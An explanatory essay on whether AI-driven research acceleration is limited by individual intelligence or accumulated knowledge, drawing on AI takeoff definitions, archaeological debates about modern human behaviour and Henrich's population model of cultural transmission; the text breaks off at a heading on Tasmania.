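# Is AI-driven acceleration limited by individual intelligence or by the accumulation of knowledge?

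## What does it mean for progress to be limited by intelligence or by accumulated knowledge?

AI companies use their own systems to write code, plan experiments and analyse results when building the next ones, and the systems may take over more of this work as they improve. Forecasters disagree about how far this could speed up AI progress, partly because they disagree about what limits the research. The limit may be intelligence, in which case a cleverer system would find in a week what present systems miss altogether, or it may be a lack of accumulated knowledge and of ways for many systems to record, check and build on what each has found.

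The same two explanations are possible for human progress. People went from stone tools to spacecraft while chimpanzees did not, either because each person thinks much better than a chimpanzee or because people copy, keep and improve what others have learned. Writers on AI have used the human case to argue for very different futures. The evidence comes partly from archaeologists, who dispute whether modern behaviour appeared suddenly or gradually, and partly from mathematical models in which skill depends on how many people learn from one another.

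### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the world. The shorter this period, the faster the takeoff. A takeoff is continuous if capabilities follow the path that past progress would have led people to expect, even if that path is steep, and discontinuous if they jump well above it. A takeoff could therefore be fast and continuous, or slow and discontinuous, with one large jump and then years before the effects reach most of the economy.

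Common definitions of AI takeoff speed do not separate limits on intelligence from limits on accumulated knowledge. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents both definitions.

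A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows at around 3%, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in living memory. The test mostly measures how abruptly growth accelerates, which is closer to continuity than to duration. A LessWrong post, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, similarly objects that a smooth takeoff could well arrive sooner, because AI would contribute to further AI work at every stage.

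A commenter on another LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, works out roughly where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls in a simple case. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling, so tripling falls just on the slow side. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people did, and AI would have added only about 12% to the total in the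 four years before that.

Nearly all of economic history passes the test. AI Impacts looked for exceptions in estimates of past world output and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years. The estimates are sparse that far back, so the older case is less certain. The older doubling coincides with the beginning of farming, which people learned and passed on, so an acceleration of this kind doesn't require better brains.

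### Learning alone and learning from others

Someone who has flour, water and an oven but doesn't know how to make bread can keep baking until a loaf comes out edible. Working something out like this, through one's own trial and reasoning, is called individual or asocial learning. Someone who watches a neighbour bake or follows a recipe is learning socially. Over many generations, bakers have copied one another and occasionally added improvements, such as leaven kept from the last batch, a better flour or a hotter oven. No single person could have invented the resulting loaf from nothing, though a beginner can learn to make it in an afternoon. Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that has built up beyond what one person could work out alone.

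Researchers have not settled on one definition of cumulative culture. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) argues that ambiguous definitions hamper the debate, and sets out core criteria that some animals may meet. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* lists four core criteria: behaviour varies, it is passed on through social learning, it improves performance, and these steps repeat over generations. By these criteria, homing pigeons qualify if successive generations fly better routes. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* describes a stricter requirement from an earlier review, that the trait go beyond what one individual could have invented alone. None of the nonhuman species in that review met it.

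The harder requirement is more useful for AI. Ten AI agents that pass a program from one to the next, each improving it a little, satisfy the four core criteria. But if one agent working ten times as long would have written the same program, passing it along has only saved time.

### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the factor whose increase would speed progress most, given the present level of the others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots helps little once the planes have run out. For example, an air force with 10 planes and 15 pilots can fly 10 planes at once. An eleventh plane would add a flight and a sixteenth pilot would not, so planes are the bottleneck, even though no plane can fly without a pilot.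 If the air force buys ten more planes, five of its 20 planes stand idle and pilots become the bottleneck.

Amodei suggests framing the question in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. Particle physicists are ingenious and have plenty of theories, but they lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. That exception matters because he expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects intelligence to make it possible to get around many of them later.

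Comparing factors like this requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can change which factor counts as the bottleneck. A 10% better model might help more than 10% more laboratory time, but cost so much more that laboratory time would help more per dollar.

It can also be hard to tell from a finished discovery whether intelligence or knowledge was scarce. Amodei thinks that having more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, partly because a small number of people make them and partly because many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes. Perhaps nobody had been clever enough to make the connection, or perhaps what some microbiologists knew was slow to reach the people who wanted to edit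 genes.

Philosophers have terms for this sort of problem. Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, start from a theory on which one thing causes another if, in at least some circumstances, changing only the first would change the second. If someone strikes a match under a pile of wood and the wood catches fire, the match and the oxygen in the room are both causes by this standard, since without either there would be no fire. But the oxygen was there all along, and only the match changed. Planer and Pain call the oxygen a potential difference maker and the striking of the match an actual difference maker, using terms from the philosopher Kenneth Waters.

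Often more than one cause changes. When a cook lights a gas burner by turning a knob and striking a match, both make an actual difference. The knob also has what Planer and Pain call specificity, because turning it a little changes the flame a little, whereas a match either lights the gas or doesn't.

Planer and Pain apply these distinctions to behavioural modernity, the set of practices such as ornaments, art and composite tools that archaeologists have used to mark fully modern human behaviour. In one possible account, inborn mental ability was like the oxygen, necessary but unchanging. Population density did change, and this made a difference. The risk of running out of food also changed, and cultural complexity rose and fell with it, as a flame does with the knob. They offer this account to show how such an explanation could fit together and do not defend it. They leave open whether inborn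 ability changed at all, but they rule out that it acted like the knob, because the modern practices appeared, disappeared and came back, and inborn ability would not have come and gone with them.

Intelligence could be necessary for research without being the bottleneck. A model that cannot follow a technical paper is no use as a researcher, but among laboratories whose models can all follow one, differences in output may come from something else.

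But intelligence could have been a background condition in human history and still be an actual difference maker in AI. An actual difference maker explains something that happened, while a bottleneck concerns what would happen if something changed now. Suppose human brains have stayed much the same for the last 50,000 years. Then brains cannot explain why technology advanced in some of those centuries and stalled in others. However, we cannot tell whether cleverer people would have achieved much more, because there were none. AI developers, by contrast, change the ability of their systems every few months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, note that AI systems can rewrite their own designs quickly and in detail, so better designs might matter far more for AI than genetic change has mattered since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

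### What each answer predicts

If progress is limited by intelligence, a better model would produce faster results in the same laboratory, with the same computers, records and budget for experiments. Running more copies of the old model, or giving them better notes, would help much less. Progress would tend to come in steps, as new models arrive.

If accumulation is the bottleneck, the new model makes little difference in the same laboratory. The pace of research then depends on whether a finding outlasts the session that produced it, whether other systems see it, whether anyone catches mistakes before others build on them, and how many experiments the laboratory can run. Fixing one of these could speed up research without a new model. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, defines a group as collectively intelligent when it produces a better result on a problem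 than its best member produces alone. In the extreme case, where agents never read one another's work, they amount to a collection of separate agents, however capable each one is.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, hold a strong form of the accumulation view. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social arrangements rather than better individual minds. For example, language let knowledge build up without each person reconstructing it, and a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) also holds that groups drive innovation, but warns that a cautious "manager" agent at the top of a single hierarchy could stifle a wild hypothesis before anyone developed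 it.

Evans and colleagues' main AI evidence is that reasoning models trained only to get answers right begin to generate debates between several points of view, and that encouraging this improves their accuracy. This result is awkward for their case because the debate takes place inside a single model. A laboratory that trains such a model ends up with one better model, which is what it needs according to the intelligence view. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives more relevant evidence from a simulated world of AI agents, in which cumulative development did not follow from intelligence or scale alone.

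On a mixed view, intelligence and accumulated knowledge multiply each other. Genewein and colleagues come close to this view. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They note that progress on one route may boost progress on the others. AI could improve AI through better designs, through reusable products of earlier work such as tools, proofs and notes, or through division of labour. They distinguish division of labour from accumulated knowledge with the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had to farm or hunt for a living, even if he had every relevant book.

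In a simple mathematical model where intelligence and knowledge multiply, new knowledge arrives at a rate of c × I × K, where I is the ability of each system, K is the stock of usable knowledge, and c is a constant. Doubling either I or K doubles the rate, and doubling both quadruples it. If I stays fixed, K grows exponentially. If I instead rises in proportion to K, because each generation of systems trains on what the previous one found, the rate is proportional to K squared, and in the model K becomes infinite in a finite time.

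AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, did something like this on a small scale. Its design stayed the same while it trained on the results of its own searches, and it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. The knowledge it accumulated became part of its ability, so intelligence and accumulated knowledge are harder to separate in AI than in people, whose children are not born knowing what their parents learned. Genewein and colleagues call growth that runs to infinity in this way hyperbolic, and note that in finite systems frictions typically flatten the curve long before that point. For example, experiments take time even for a digital researcher that thinks very fast. Self-improvement may also stall or go wrong if nobody can tell whether the new system is better than the old one.

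An experiment could in principle separate the three views, by changing the model and the means of sharing one at a time. Suppose a laboratory solves 10 problems a month. With invented numbers, the views would predict something like this:

| View | Better model only | Better sharing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the bottleneck | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Accumulation is the bottleneck | 10 | 20 | 20 |
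| The two multiply | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A result like the one in the first row would hold only for that laboratory at that time. Once the laboratory has the better model, too little sharing may limit its progress.

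## Did modern human behaviour appear suddenly or gradually?

Archaeologists cannot test by experiment whether greater intelligence or closer contact between people produced modern behaviour, so they have to infer the cause from when new practices appeared. If a genetic change made people better thinkers, new practices should have appeared soon after it spread, and lasted. If people built up knowledge slowly and sometimes lost it, the same practices should appear at different times in different places, with gaps. Most of what archaeologists have learned since the 1990s fits the slow, uneven pattern better.

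The dispute centres on the period between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Around then, the Middle Palaeolithic gave way to the Upper Palaeolithic in Europe and western Asia. Neanderthals lived across much of that region during the Middle Palaeolithic. The rough African equivalents of these periods are the Middle Stone Age, which began about 300,000 years ago, and the Later Stone Age.

### A late change in the brain

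The archaeologist Richard Klein made the best-known argument for a sudden change. His paper *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (Klein 1995) listed ten kinds of evidence that he thought first appeared between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. They included undeniable art, standardised tools of bone and ivory, fishing, relatively elaborate graves, and good stone carried for scores or even hundreds of kilometres. Before then, Africans with modern or nearly modern skeletons left much the same archaeological remains as Neanderthals.

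Klein proposed that the brain had changed. Earlier advances in toolmaking had roughly coincided with increases in brain size, and until about 50,000 years ago anatomy and behaviour both changed very slowly. After that, bodies stayed much the same while behaviour changed faster and faster. A new ability to innovate would account for this, because people who can invent a warmer coat don't need to evolve a different body. But brains had reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago, so Klein argued that the change must have been in how the brain was organised, and suggested that it allowed rapid, fully grammatical speech. By 2000 he was attributing modern behaviour to a "selectively advantageous genetic mutation". MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) presents that passage alongside the main opposing view.

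Klein considered the alternative that people had long been capable of modern behaviour and began to show it only after some social or technological change. He objected that this doesn't explain why society or technology changed so abruptly. His own explanation, a mutation, avoids that problem because mutations happen by chance. However, Klein admitted that it would be very hard to test, because a fossil skull shows the size of a brain but very little about its organisation.

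Europe seemed to offer the clearest case of sudden change. At many sites, Upper Palaeolithic layers lie directly on top of Neanderthal ones with no sign of a gap or transition, which suggested to Klein that modern humans had replaced Neanderthals within decades or centuries. Mellars (1996) argued that the new behaviour had let modern humans compete with the Neanderthals and eventually replace them, but that it must have originated outside Europe. This weakens Europe as evidence for a sudden invention, because a break between layers can show when modern humans arrived, but they may have spent tens of thousands of years developing the behaviour before then.

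### Older finds in Africa

In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the idea of a revolution came from treating Europe as the standard and overlooking the African evidence. Many of the supposedly new practices, including bone tools, long-distance trade, fishing and the use of pigment, had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. The African sites were far apart in space and time, which suggested to McBrearty and Brooks that people had developed modern behaviour gradually in Africa and later carried it elsewhere.

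Later discoveries strengthened their case. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes people in Africa mixing ochre, an iron-rich earth, into pigments around 100,000 years ago and piercing sea shells to wear as ornaments. By about 80,000 years ago, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving geometric patterns on plaques. By 72,000 years ago or earlier, people at nearby Pinnacle Point were hardening material with fire, a multi-stage process that probably required planning. At the other end of the continent, people at Taforalt in Morocco wore shell beads about 82,000 years ago, although the cave lies well inland.

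The age of some other practices has moved back much further. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, gives dates that can be set against several items on Klein's list:

| Klein's sign of modern behaviour, from 50,000–40,000 years ago | Earlier evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped bone tools | Systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 | Key |
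| Remains of structures | Wooden structures by at least 400,000 years ago | Key |
| Toolkits that differ by region | Still Bay stone points in southern Africa, 77,000–70,000 years ago | Key |
| Art and ornaments | Pierced shells around 100,000 years ago, engraved plaques around 80,000 | *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* |

Klein would not have accepted every row. He asked for standardised bone tools and "incontrovertible" art, in the form of fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented layers. He discounted isolated objects, which can slip down from younger layers or get their shape by accident. In 1995 he thought the most serious evidence of that kind against his view was a set of barbed points from Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which other researchers had dated to between 155,000 and 90,000 years ago. If the dates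 were right, he wrote, modern behaviour might be as old as modern anatomy, but someone would then have to explain why larger collections from other African sites of the same age had no such points and no sign of fishing.

Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, treat that unevenness as the main thing to explain. They reviewed the African evidence region by region and found no point at which the full set of modern practices appeared together. They also reject steady progress across the continent. Many innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods of little change or accumulation. They think people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that the differences had several causes, especially population size and how well populations were connected. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas had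 earlier proposed a mathematical version of the population explanation.

According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, the archaeologist Nicholas Conard argues that modern behaviour had several origins around the world, some outside Africa. *Middle and Later Stone Age chronology of Kisese II rockshelter* found that change was uneven even within East Africa. At Kisese II in Tanzania, ostrich-eggshell beads and small blunted-edge blades appear by 46,000 to 42,000 years ago, but the wider shift to Later Stone Age tools began only between 39,000 and 34,300 years ago.

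The archaeologist John Shea rejects the category of modern behaviour altogether in *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist). A list of modern traits depends on what survives in the ground, and archaeologists can disagree about whether a particular object counts. Shea would rather study how much behaviour varied and what problems it solved. By his reasoning, a group without bone needles may simply have lived somewhere warm. Pigment is also ambiguous evidence. *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri & Manuel Will* (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2024) summarises an interview in which Scerri and Will discuss ochre as a possible sunblock as well as a paint. Klein thought people might have used similar minerals to treat hides.

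### Practices that disappeared and came back

Southern Africa has the best-known case of practices that did not last. Toolmakers there made finely worked Still Bay points for several thousand years and then stopped. People of the Howiesons Poort tradition, usually dated to about 65,000 to 60,000 years ago, made small blades with one edge blunted, probably to fit into handles. They also engraved patterns on ostrich-eggshell containers. At many sites their successors returned to larger, less standardised tools. Much later, toolmakers in several parts of Africa took up small blunted blades again.

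A single mutation does not explain this sequence well, whatever its date. A mutation that spread 50,000 years ago would have come too late to explain the beads and engravings at Blombos. *The acheulean handaxe* finds that an earlier improvement in the brain, around 100,000 years ago, could explain why modern practices appeared at several African sites by 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but not why they disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later returned. Once everyone in a population carries a useful gene, it doesn't normally vanish for thousands of years and then come back, but a craft can disappear when its last few teachers die.

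Defenders of the mutation explanation have three possible replies. The first is that some of the gaps may be failures of preservation. If people wore beads at every site but only one site in ten preserved them, archaeologists who dug five sites would have about a 59% chance of finding none. Poor preservation could therefore explain why any single item is missing, but this is less plausible for stone tools, which survive well and changed in style along with the other practices.

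Groups with the mutation might also have died out and been replaced by groups without it. This would require a separate local extinction for each disappearance, and the gene would have to survive elsewhere and return. Finally, the mutation might have been necessary but not sufficient, as Planer and Pain say oxygen is for a fire. Modern practices could then come and go among people who all had the gene. But something else, such as the number of people in contact, would have to explain the timing, which was Klein's main evidence for the mutation.

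However, something important does seem to have happened around 50,000 years ago. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* notes that people had left Africa earlier, probably during wet periods such as the one about 125,000 years ago, but left no detectable ancestry in people living outside Africa today. Most of those people's ancestry comes from a migration that began about 50,000 years ago. The paper proposes that this migration succeeded because, from about 70,000 years ago, people in Africa had learned to live in a wider range of habitats, including forests and deserts. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa immediately preceded the out-of-Africa migration*, a genetic study, suggests that people from the southern coast may have brought important practices to eastern Africa. Both accounts explain the later migrants' success without a new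 mutation, although neither rules one out.

### Neanderthals

The sudden view also predicts that people without the new brain could not behave in modern ways. Klein saw the Châtelperronian as a problem for this prediction. This toolmaking tradition lasted one or two thousand years in France and northern Spain, sometime between 42,000 and 36,000 years ago. At the Grotte du Renne, a French cave, excavators found carefully shaped bone tools, pendants and the probable remains of huts, along with three teeth with Neanderthal features. At another French site, a partial Neanderthal skeleton lay with Châtelperronian stone tools.

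Klein was tempted to conclude that the Neanderthals had copied their new neighbours. But he saw that if Neanderthals could learn to make pendants and bone tools, their brains did not prevent it, and he could not convincingly explain why they didn't adopt the new practices more widely and survive.

Copying also cannot explain Neanderthal finds from before modern humans arrived. The archaeologists João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico, whose work American Scientist cites, argue that Neanderthal pigments, pierced beads and burials show that symbols were never unique to *Homo sapiens*. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts over red markings in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, although other specialists dispute whether the crusts give reliable ages. *Neandertal Demise* reviews eleven archaeological explanations for why Neanderthals died out and judges all of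 them flawed. Most of these explanations assume that Neanderthals were in some way inferior to modern humans.

Planer and Pain think archaeologists agree reasonably well that *Homo sapiens* developed technology and symbols further than Neanderthals did. But such differences of degree can come from small, scattered populations as well as from different brains.

### Counting steps and measuring edges

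Beads and engravings are rare, so the date of the earliest known example depends heavily on luck. Stone tools are far more common and go back 3.3 million years, so researchers can measure change over a much longer period.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make different stone tools. To estimate how complex a tool could get without cumulative culture, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, inexperienced people's attempts to make stone tools in experiments, and experiments in which flakes were struck at random. These took between one and six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

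ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million* years reports that the archaeological sample covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four steps, which a beginner could easily manage. From then until 600,000 years ago they had four to seven, only slightly more than the comparison tools, and since then they have had five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. That is more than ten times as long ago as Klein's change, and possibly before the split between Neanderthals and modern humans.

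The comparison is indirect, because nobody can test what an untaught person of 600,000 years ago could have invented. A single range for the last 600,000 years also does not show when in that period people first used the longest sequences. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people began to build on one another's work only 50,000 years ago.

A sharp edge is the useful part of most stone tools, so researchers measure toolmaking efficiency as the millimetres of edge produced from each gram of stone. *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates* (Muller and Clarkson, 2016) reports an experiment in which an expert and a less experienced toolmaker broke up 44 blocks of flint using eight techniques from different periods. The largest improvement came with techniques of the Middle Palaeolithic and Middle Stone Age, which both Neanderthals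 and early *Homo sapiens* used. One of these was Levallois, in which the toolmaker shapes a block so that the next blow removes a flake of a planned form. The experiment did not support the common belief that efficiency jumped again in the Upper Palaeolithic, although some still later techniques were more efficient.

Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, measured more than 5,000 ancient stone pieces from five rock shelters in southern Jordan. Blades became much more common at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, but the amount of cutting edge per gram of stone was at its lowest then, and it rose clearly only in the next phase, when people began making much smaller blades. This rise conflicts less with the experiment than it seems to, because the experiment compared techniques on blocks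 of similar size, while most of the gain in Jordan came from making many kinds of piece narrower and thinner.

Getting less cutting edge per gram of stone did not necessarily mean worse toolmaking. Kadowaki and colleagues point out that large, thick blades waste stone but can be resharpened many times, which suits people who travel a lot and carry their tools. A measure of efficiency can therefore fall because people's circumstances changed, without any change in their ability to think.

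Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) review several such series in *Through Time and Across Traits* and find that the main measures of stone technology do not rise together. Edge per gram rises sharply until the Middle Palaeolithic and then shows no significant increase. The number of manufacturing steps stays almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rises. Blades get narrower and thinner from the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago, to the last 12,000 years. The greatest distance people moved stone grows from local to several hundred kilometres by the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, though this series combines separate studies from different regions.

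Someone who used only one of these measures could date the crucial change to 600,000 years ago, 300,000 years ago or later than 50,000 years ago. The choice of timescale matters as much. Klein's "abrupt" change took up to 10,000 years, which is only 0.3% of the time since the first known stone tools. But that is about 400 generations, so the people living through it may not have noticed anything unusual. Conversely, Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite research on brain size in which an increase that looks gradual over millions of years consists, in finer detail, of episodes of growth separated by periods with little lasting change.

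### Genes for a modern mind

Researchers can use ancient DNA to look for Klein's mutation more directly. They can compare the DNA of Neanderthals and living people, find the few genes for which nearly all living people share a version that Neanderthals lacked, and test what the difference does in animals or cells.

The first well-known candidate was FOXP2, a gene that causes severe speech problems when one copy is damaged. In 2002, researchers in Germany compared it across species and concluded that the human version had emerged around 100,000 years ago. According to Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER*, Klein welcomed the result and thought it established that genes could have changed human thinking even after the brain reached its modern size. Later work removed most of that support. Geneticists found the same version in Neanderthal DNA, so it probably arose before the two lineages separated.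 In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no sign of recent selection on the gene in a larger and more diverse set of human genomes. The earlier signal had come largely from the small, unrepresentative sample in the original study.

Two newer candidate genes do differ between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version of TKTL1, which differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid, led mouse and ferret embryos to produce more of the cells that give rise to neurons in the outer layer of the brain. Roberto Herai and colleagues replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version, which is hard to explain if modern behaviour depends on the modern version. In 2025, Yoko Tajima and colleagues reported that mice given the modern human version of NOVA1, a gene that affects how nerve cells process the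 instructions from many other genes, made different calls from mice without it.

These experiments show that small genetic differences can affect how a brain develops or how an animal communicates, but not that *Homo sapiens* thought better than Neanderthals. Neither change has been dated to 50,000 years ago. Timing is a more general problem for Klein's proposal, because some African populations began to separate well over 100,000 years ago, and all their living descendants talk, make art and learn complicated skills. Either the necessary genes were present before the separation, or a later mutation spread to every population. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) uses the early separation to argue that people already had the capacity for language 135,000 years ago.

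Even a well-dated genetic change might have followed a change in behaviour. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* asks whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it. As an example of the second, Key describes how several populations evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood as they took up herding, because adults who could drink the milk had an advantage. Genes that helped people learn to speak or make tools could have spread in the same way, among people who already spoke and made tools.

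### The gap between anatomy and behaviour

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. If modern behaviour began 50,000 years ago, people with largely modern bodies lived for 250,000 years without it. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called a version of this puzzle the sapient paradox, and extended it to the longer delay before farming and settled life. McBrearty and Brooks reduced the gap by placing the first signs of modern behaviour near the beginning of the Middle Stone Age, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago.

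Part of the gap may be biological. *From fossils to mind* notes that the earliest *Homo sapiens* did not have the rounded brain of people today, and that only fossils less than 35,000 years old fall within the present range of shapes. This is the best physical evidence that brains kept changing after they reached their modern size, but nobody knows whether or how the rounder shape affected thinking. The people who made the beads and engravings at Blombos lived some 40,000 years before the first skulls in the modern range, so those practices apparently did not require a fully modern brain shape.

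The paradox also depends on the assumption that people use an ability as soon as they have it. People first wrote a little over 5,000 years ago, and children from societies that had never used writing have since learned to read. Their ancestors could presumably have learned too, long before there was anything to read. Similarly, people capable of making Still Bay points would leave no trace of that ability if they had no one to learn the technique from.

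An impressive find therefore shows that its makers had at least the ability it required, but people who left no such finds may have been just as capable. The beads and engravings show that some Africans had the abilities needed to make them by 100,000 to 75,000 years ago. They don't show whether the average person then could reason as well as people do now, and a modest difference wouldn't be visible in the stone tools. A finished tool also doesn't show whether its maker was a brilliant inventor or had carefully learned the technique from someone else.

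The repeated losses are strong evidence against a single late mutation as the cause of modern behaviour, but much weaker evidence against a slow improvement in intelligence over hundreds of thousands of years. Brains had not yet reached their present size when the number of toolmaking steps began to rise, about 600,000 years ago. That rise could have come from better thinking, better copying, or each encouraging the other.

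## How can a larger population keep and improve knowledge?

A population can lose a craft even if everyone in it is still able to learn it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) proposes a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, people in large and small populations have the same inborn ability, but a large population keeps and improves skills that a small one gradually loses.

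### Copying the best person

Suppose N people make fishing nets, each with some level of skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse, because they misremember a knot or never see an important step. But they don't all make the same mistakes, and occasionally a lucky mistake or an experiment produces a better net than the one being copied. The generation after that copies whoever is best by then.

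Henrich draws each learner's skill from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The curve peaks at a skill α below that of the person copied, so α, the copying loss, is how far a typical learner falls short. The copying spread, β, is how much learners differ in what they pick up, and a larger β makes the curve wider.

On a curve of this shape, the best of N people is on average β ln N more skilled than the average person. (The natural logarithm, ln N, is the power to which one raises e, about 2.718, to get N.) Learners therefore gain β ln N by copying the best person instead of an average one. Copying imperfectly costs them α − 0.577β on average, slightly less than α because the long upper tail pulls the average above the peak. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the gain minus the loss:

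change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The change is zero at the critical population size:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x. Skill improves in populations larger than N* and decays in smaller ones.

For example, if α is 8 and β is 1, N* is about 1,670. Among 4,000 learners, the best is expected to be 8.29 units above the mean. The average learner falls 7.42 units short of the person copied, so skill grows by 0.87 per generation. Among 800 learners, the best is expected to be only 6.68 units above the mean, and with the same copying loss, skill falls by 0.74. Only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the person copied, so the chance that at least one does is 74% with 4,000 learners and 24% with 800.

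The same calculation for an easier and a harder skill, with β still 1, gives:

| Copying loss (α) | Critical size (N*) | Change per generation, N = 800 | Change per generation, N = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +0.26 | +1.87 |
| 8 | 1,670 | −0.74 | +0.87 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.74 | −0.13 |

A population that shrank from 4,000 learners to 800 would keep improving the easiest of these skills but start to lose the middle one. Simulations in *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, give critical sizes of about 639 for the easiest skill and 4,806 for the hardest, close to the formula's values. Henrich also tried a differently shaped curve and found the same general pattern.

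Children often learn from a parent instead of the best person around. Henrich allowed for this by having learners copy the best person only part of the time. If they do so 30% of the time, skill changes 30% as fast, but N* stays the same. However, his equation includes no average loss of skill between parent and child. If children fell as far short of their parents as other learners do of the people they copy, N* would be far higher.

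In the basic model, skill rises or falls forever at a steady rate. In *Model 9*, a programming tutorial, Mesoudi suggests letting the copying loss, α, rise with skill, because more advanced techniques are harder to copy. Skill then stops improving once α reaches β(0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of learners. With β at 1, that limit is about 7.3 for 800 learners and 8.9 for 4,000, so the larger population settles at a higher level of skill.

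### Better copying or more people

Reducing the copying loss α by β has the same effect as multiplying the population by e, or about 2.7. In the example, 800 people with a copying loss of 8 lose skill. If they cut the loss to 7, they gain 0.26 per generation. With a loss of 8, the same gain would take about 2,170 people. Each doubling of the population adds only 0.69β per generation, so going from 800 learners to 1,600 adds no more than going from one to two.

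An improvement of one β is substantial, though, because the median learner would have to do as well as someone who now does better than about 77% of learners. *Demography* suggests that teaching might achieve this. A better memory or a quicker understanding of why each step matters might also do so. Henrich says that α depends on both the task and how people think.

Henrich assumes that mental abilities are the same in all human groups, so he explains differences between groups by population size. But if two species differ in how well they copy, his model allows a small population of good learners to outdo a larger population of poor ones.

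A larger spread also helps, because more learners make mistakes large enough to produce something better. If β rises from 1 to 1.25 while α stays at 8, N* falls from about 1,670 to about 340. If everyone copied the best person perfectly, α and β would both be zero, and the whole population would match that person after one generation and then stop improving. This is relevant to AI systems that can copy files exactly.

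Montrey and Shultz (2020) suggest in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* that cumulative culture probably depends far more on preserving information reliably than on refining it efficiently. But in their model, accurate social learning evolves more easily where individual learning takes little effort and is common. So people who often work things out for themselves may also be the ones who benefit from careful copying.

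Henrich's assumption that everyone can find and copy the best person becomes less realistic as a population grows. Someone who knows 50 net-makers gains little, at least directly, from a thousand more they never meet. In *Innovativeness, population size and cumulative cultural evolution*, Kobayashi and Aoki (2012) simulated learners who could copy only the best of a limited number of acquaintances. When learners knew only a small fraction of the population, raising the chance that a learner would surpass the person they copied improved skill more than a proportional increase in population did.

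### What Tasmania lost

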